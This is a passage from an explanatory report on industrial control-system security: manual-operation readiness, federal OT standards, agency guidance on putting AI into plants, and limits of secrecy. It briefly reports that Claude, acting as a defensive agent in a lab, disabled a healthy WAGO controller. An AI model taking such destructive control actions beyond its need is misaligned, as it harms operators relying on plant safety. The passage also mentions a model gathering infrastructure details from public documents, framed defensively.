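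Many operators aren't ready to run their systems manually for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a SANS Institute survey, cited by the coalition, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The other 85% would not necessarily fail their customers, because partial service may be enough in an emergency. But a damaged controller can take weeks to replace, and a small crew can't staff 20 remote pumping stations for that long. As well as a manual procedure, utilities need spare parts and agreements to borrow staff from neighbouring utilities.

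A power grid already has some of this protection because other plants can replace one that stops. Sabin relays a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days but didn't affect the country's wider supply. A town with one water plant has no such backup. Manual operation also can't recover stolen data or undo harm that happens before anyone notices, such as a wrong chemical dose, so prevention is still necessary in those cases.

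The coalition also wants the government to secure its own buildings. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that it asked CISA in October for binding minimum standards for federal agencies' industrial systems. Civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, many with automated heating, power and door locks. The standards would not bind private utilities, but they could show how much compliance costs before anyone requires it elsewhere.

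### Using AI inside control systems

Operators also want to use AI to run their plants, for example to predict when a pump will fail. This can save money, but it adds another program that may make mistakes or give an intruder a way in. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, jointly issued guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

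CISA and its partners mention the risk of drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the process. For example, a model might learn how much water a new pump delivers at a given power. Years later the worn pump delivers less, so the model's advice is wrong even though nobody has attacked or changed the model. They also mention the risk that using AI leads staff or software to bypass a safety procedure.

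The agencies advise operators to use AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. In its summary, the NSA recommends sending plant data to a separate AI system where appropriate. If data can only flow out of the plant, a model that is wrong or under an intruder's control can give bad advice but can't open a valve. The agencies also advise operators to test and monitor the AI, keep a person involved in critical decisions, and have fail-safe mechanisms that limit the damage if the AI fails.

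Human approval is only a check if the person has time to think. An operator who receives 300 suggestions in a 12-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other work, and will probably start approving them automatically. A physical limit, such as a valve that can't deliver a dangerous dose, works even when no one is paying attention.

The guidance is not binding, and it may conflict with the push to use AI for defence. A defensive agent with read-only access can't isolate a hijacked controller, but an agent that can change settings might disable a healthy controller, as Claude did with the WAGO device in Forescout's laboratory. A sensible compromise is to let an agent act freely in the office network but only give advice in the plant.

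### Does secrecy still help?

Governments also try to keep infrastructure details away from intruders. In the United States, security information that infrastructure owners voluntarily give the government is exempt from public-records requests under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission restricts access to detailed information about the design and weaknesses of energy infrastructure, but not to information that gives only its general location. Under a 2018 law, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but they don't have to send the agency the assessment.

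These rules protect particular documents and details, but an intruder may learn more by combining several documents that are harmless on their own. A purchase notice may name a controller, a job advertisement may name the remote-access software, and a planning application may identify the pumping station. If 500 utilities each published 12 such documents, a person would need 1,000 hours to read them all at ten minutes per document. Language models can read them within a day, so the volume of public information no longer gives much protection.

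Removing documents at random doesn't help much either. Suppose an intruder needs four facts about a plant, and each fact appears in three of the 12 documents. If the utility removes six documents at random, the chance that at least one fact disappears completely is

(4 × 84 − 6) / 924 ≈ 36%.

The intruder still has all four facts in the other 64% of cases. But if the utility removes the three documents that share one of those facts, the intruder can't get that fact from the rest. Removing three well-chosen documents can therefore work better than removing six carelessly chosen ones, provided that no archive holds copies and a model can't guess the missing fact.

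Network diagrams, configuration files, control programs and lists of unrepaired flaws are worth protecting because they contain facts that are hard to guess or find in public manuals. Operators probably don't need to protect the name of the company that made their pumps. At Monterrey, Claude learned from public manuals what the gateway did but couldn't guess its password. Manuals also don't explain what each value in a particular plant's controllers means.

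Secrecy also prevents residents from judging whether their utility is safe, and outside researchers who find an exposed controller may not be able to work out whom to warn. Before restricting any documents, a utility could give a model only the public ones about its plant and ask what it can infer. If the model can work out the remote connection, the utility should secure that connection, because removing the documents won't protect it from anyone who has already read them.
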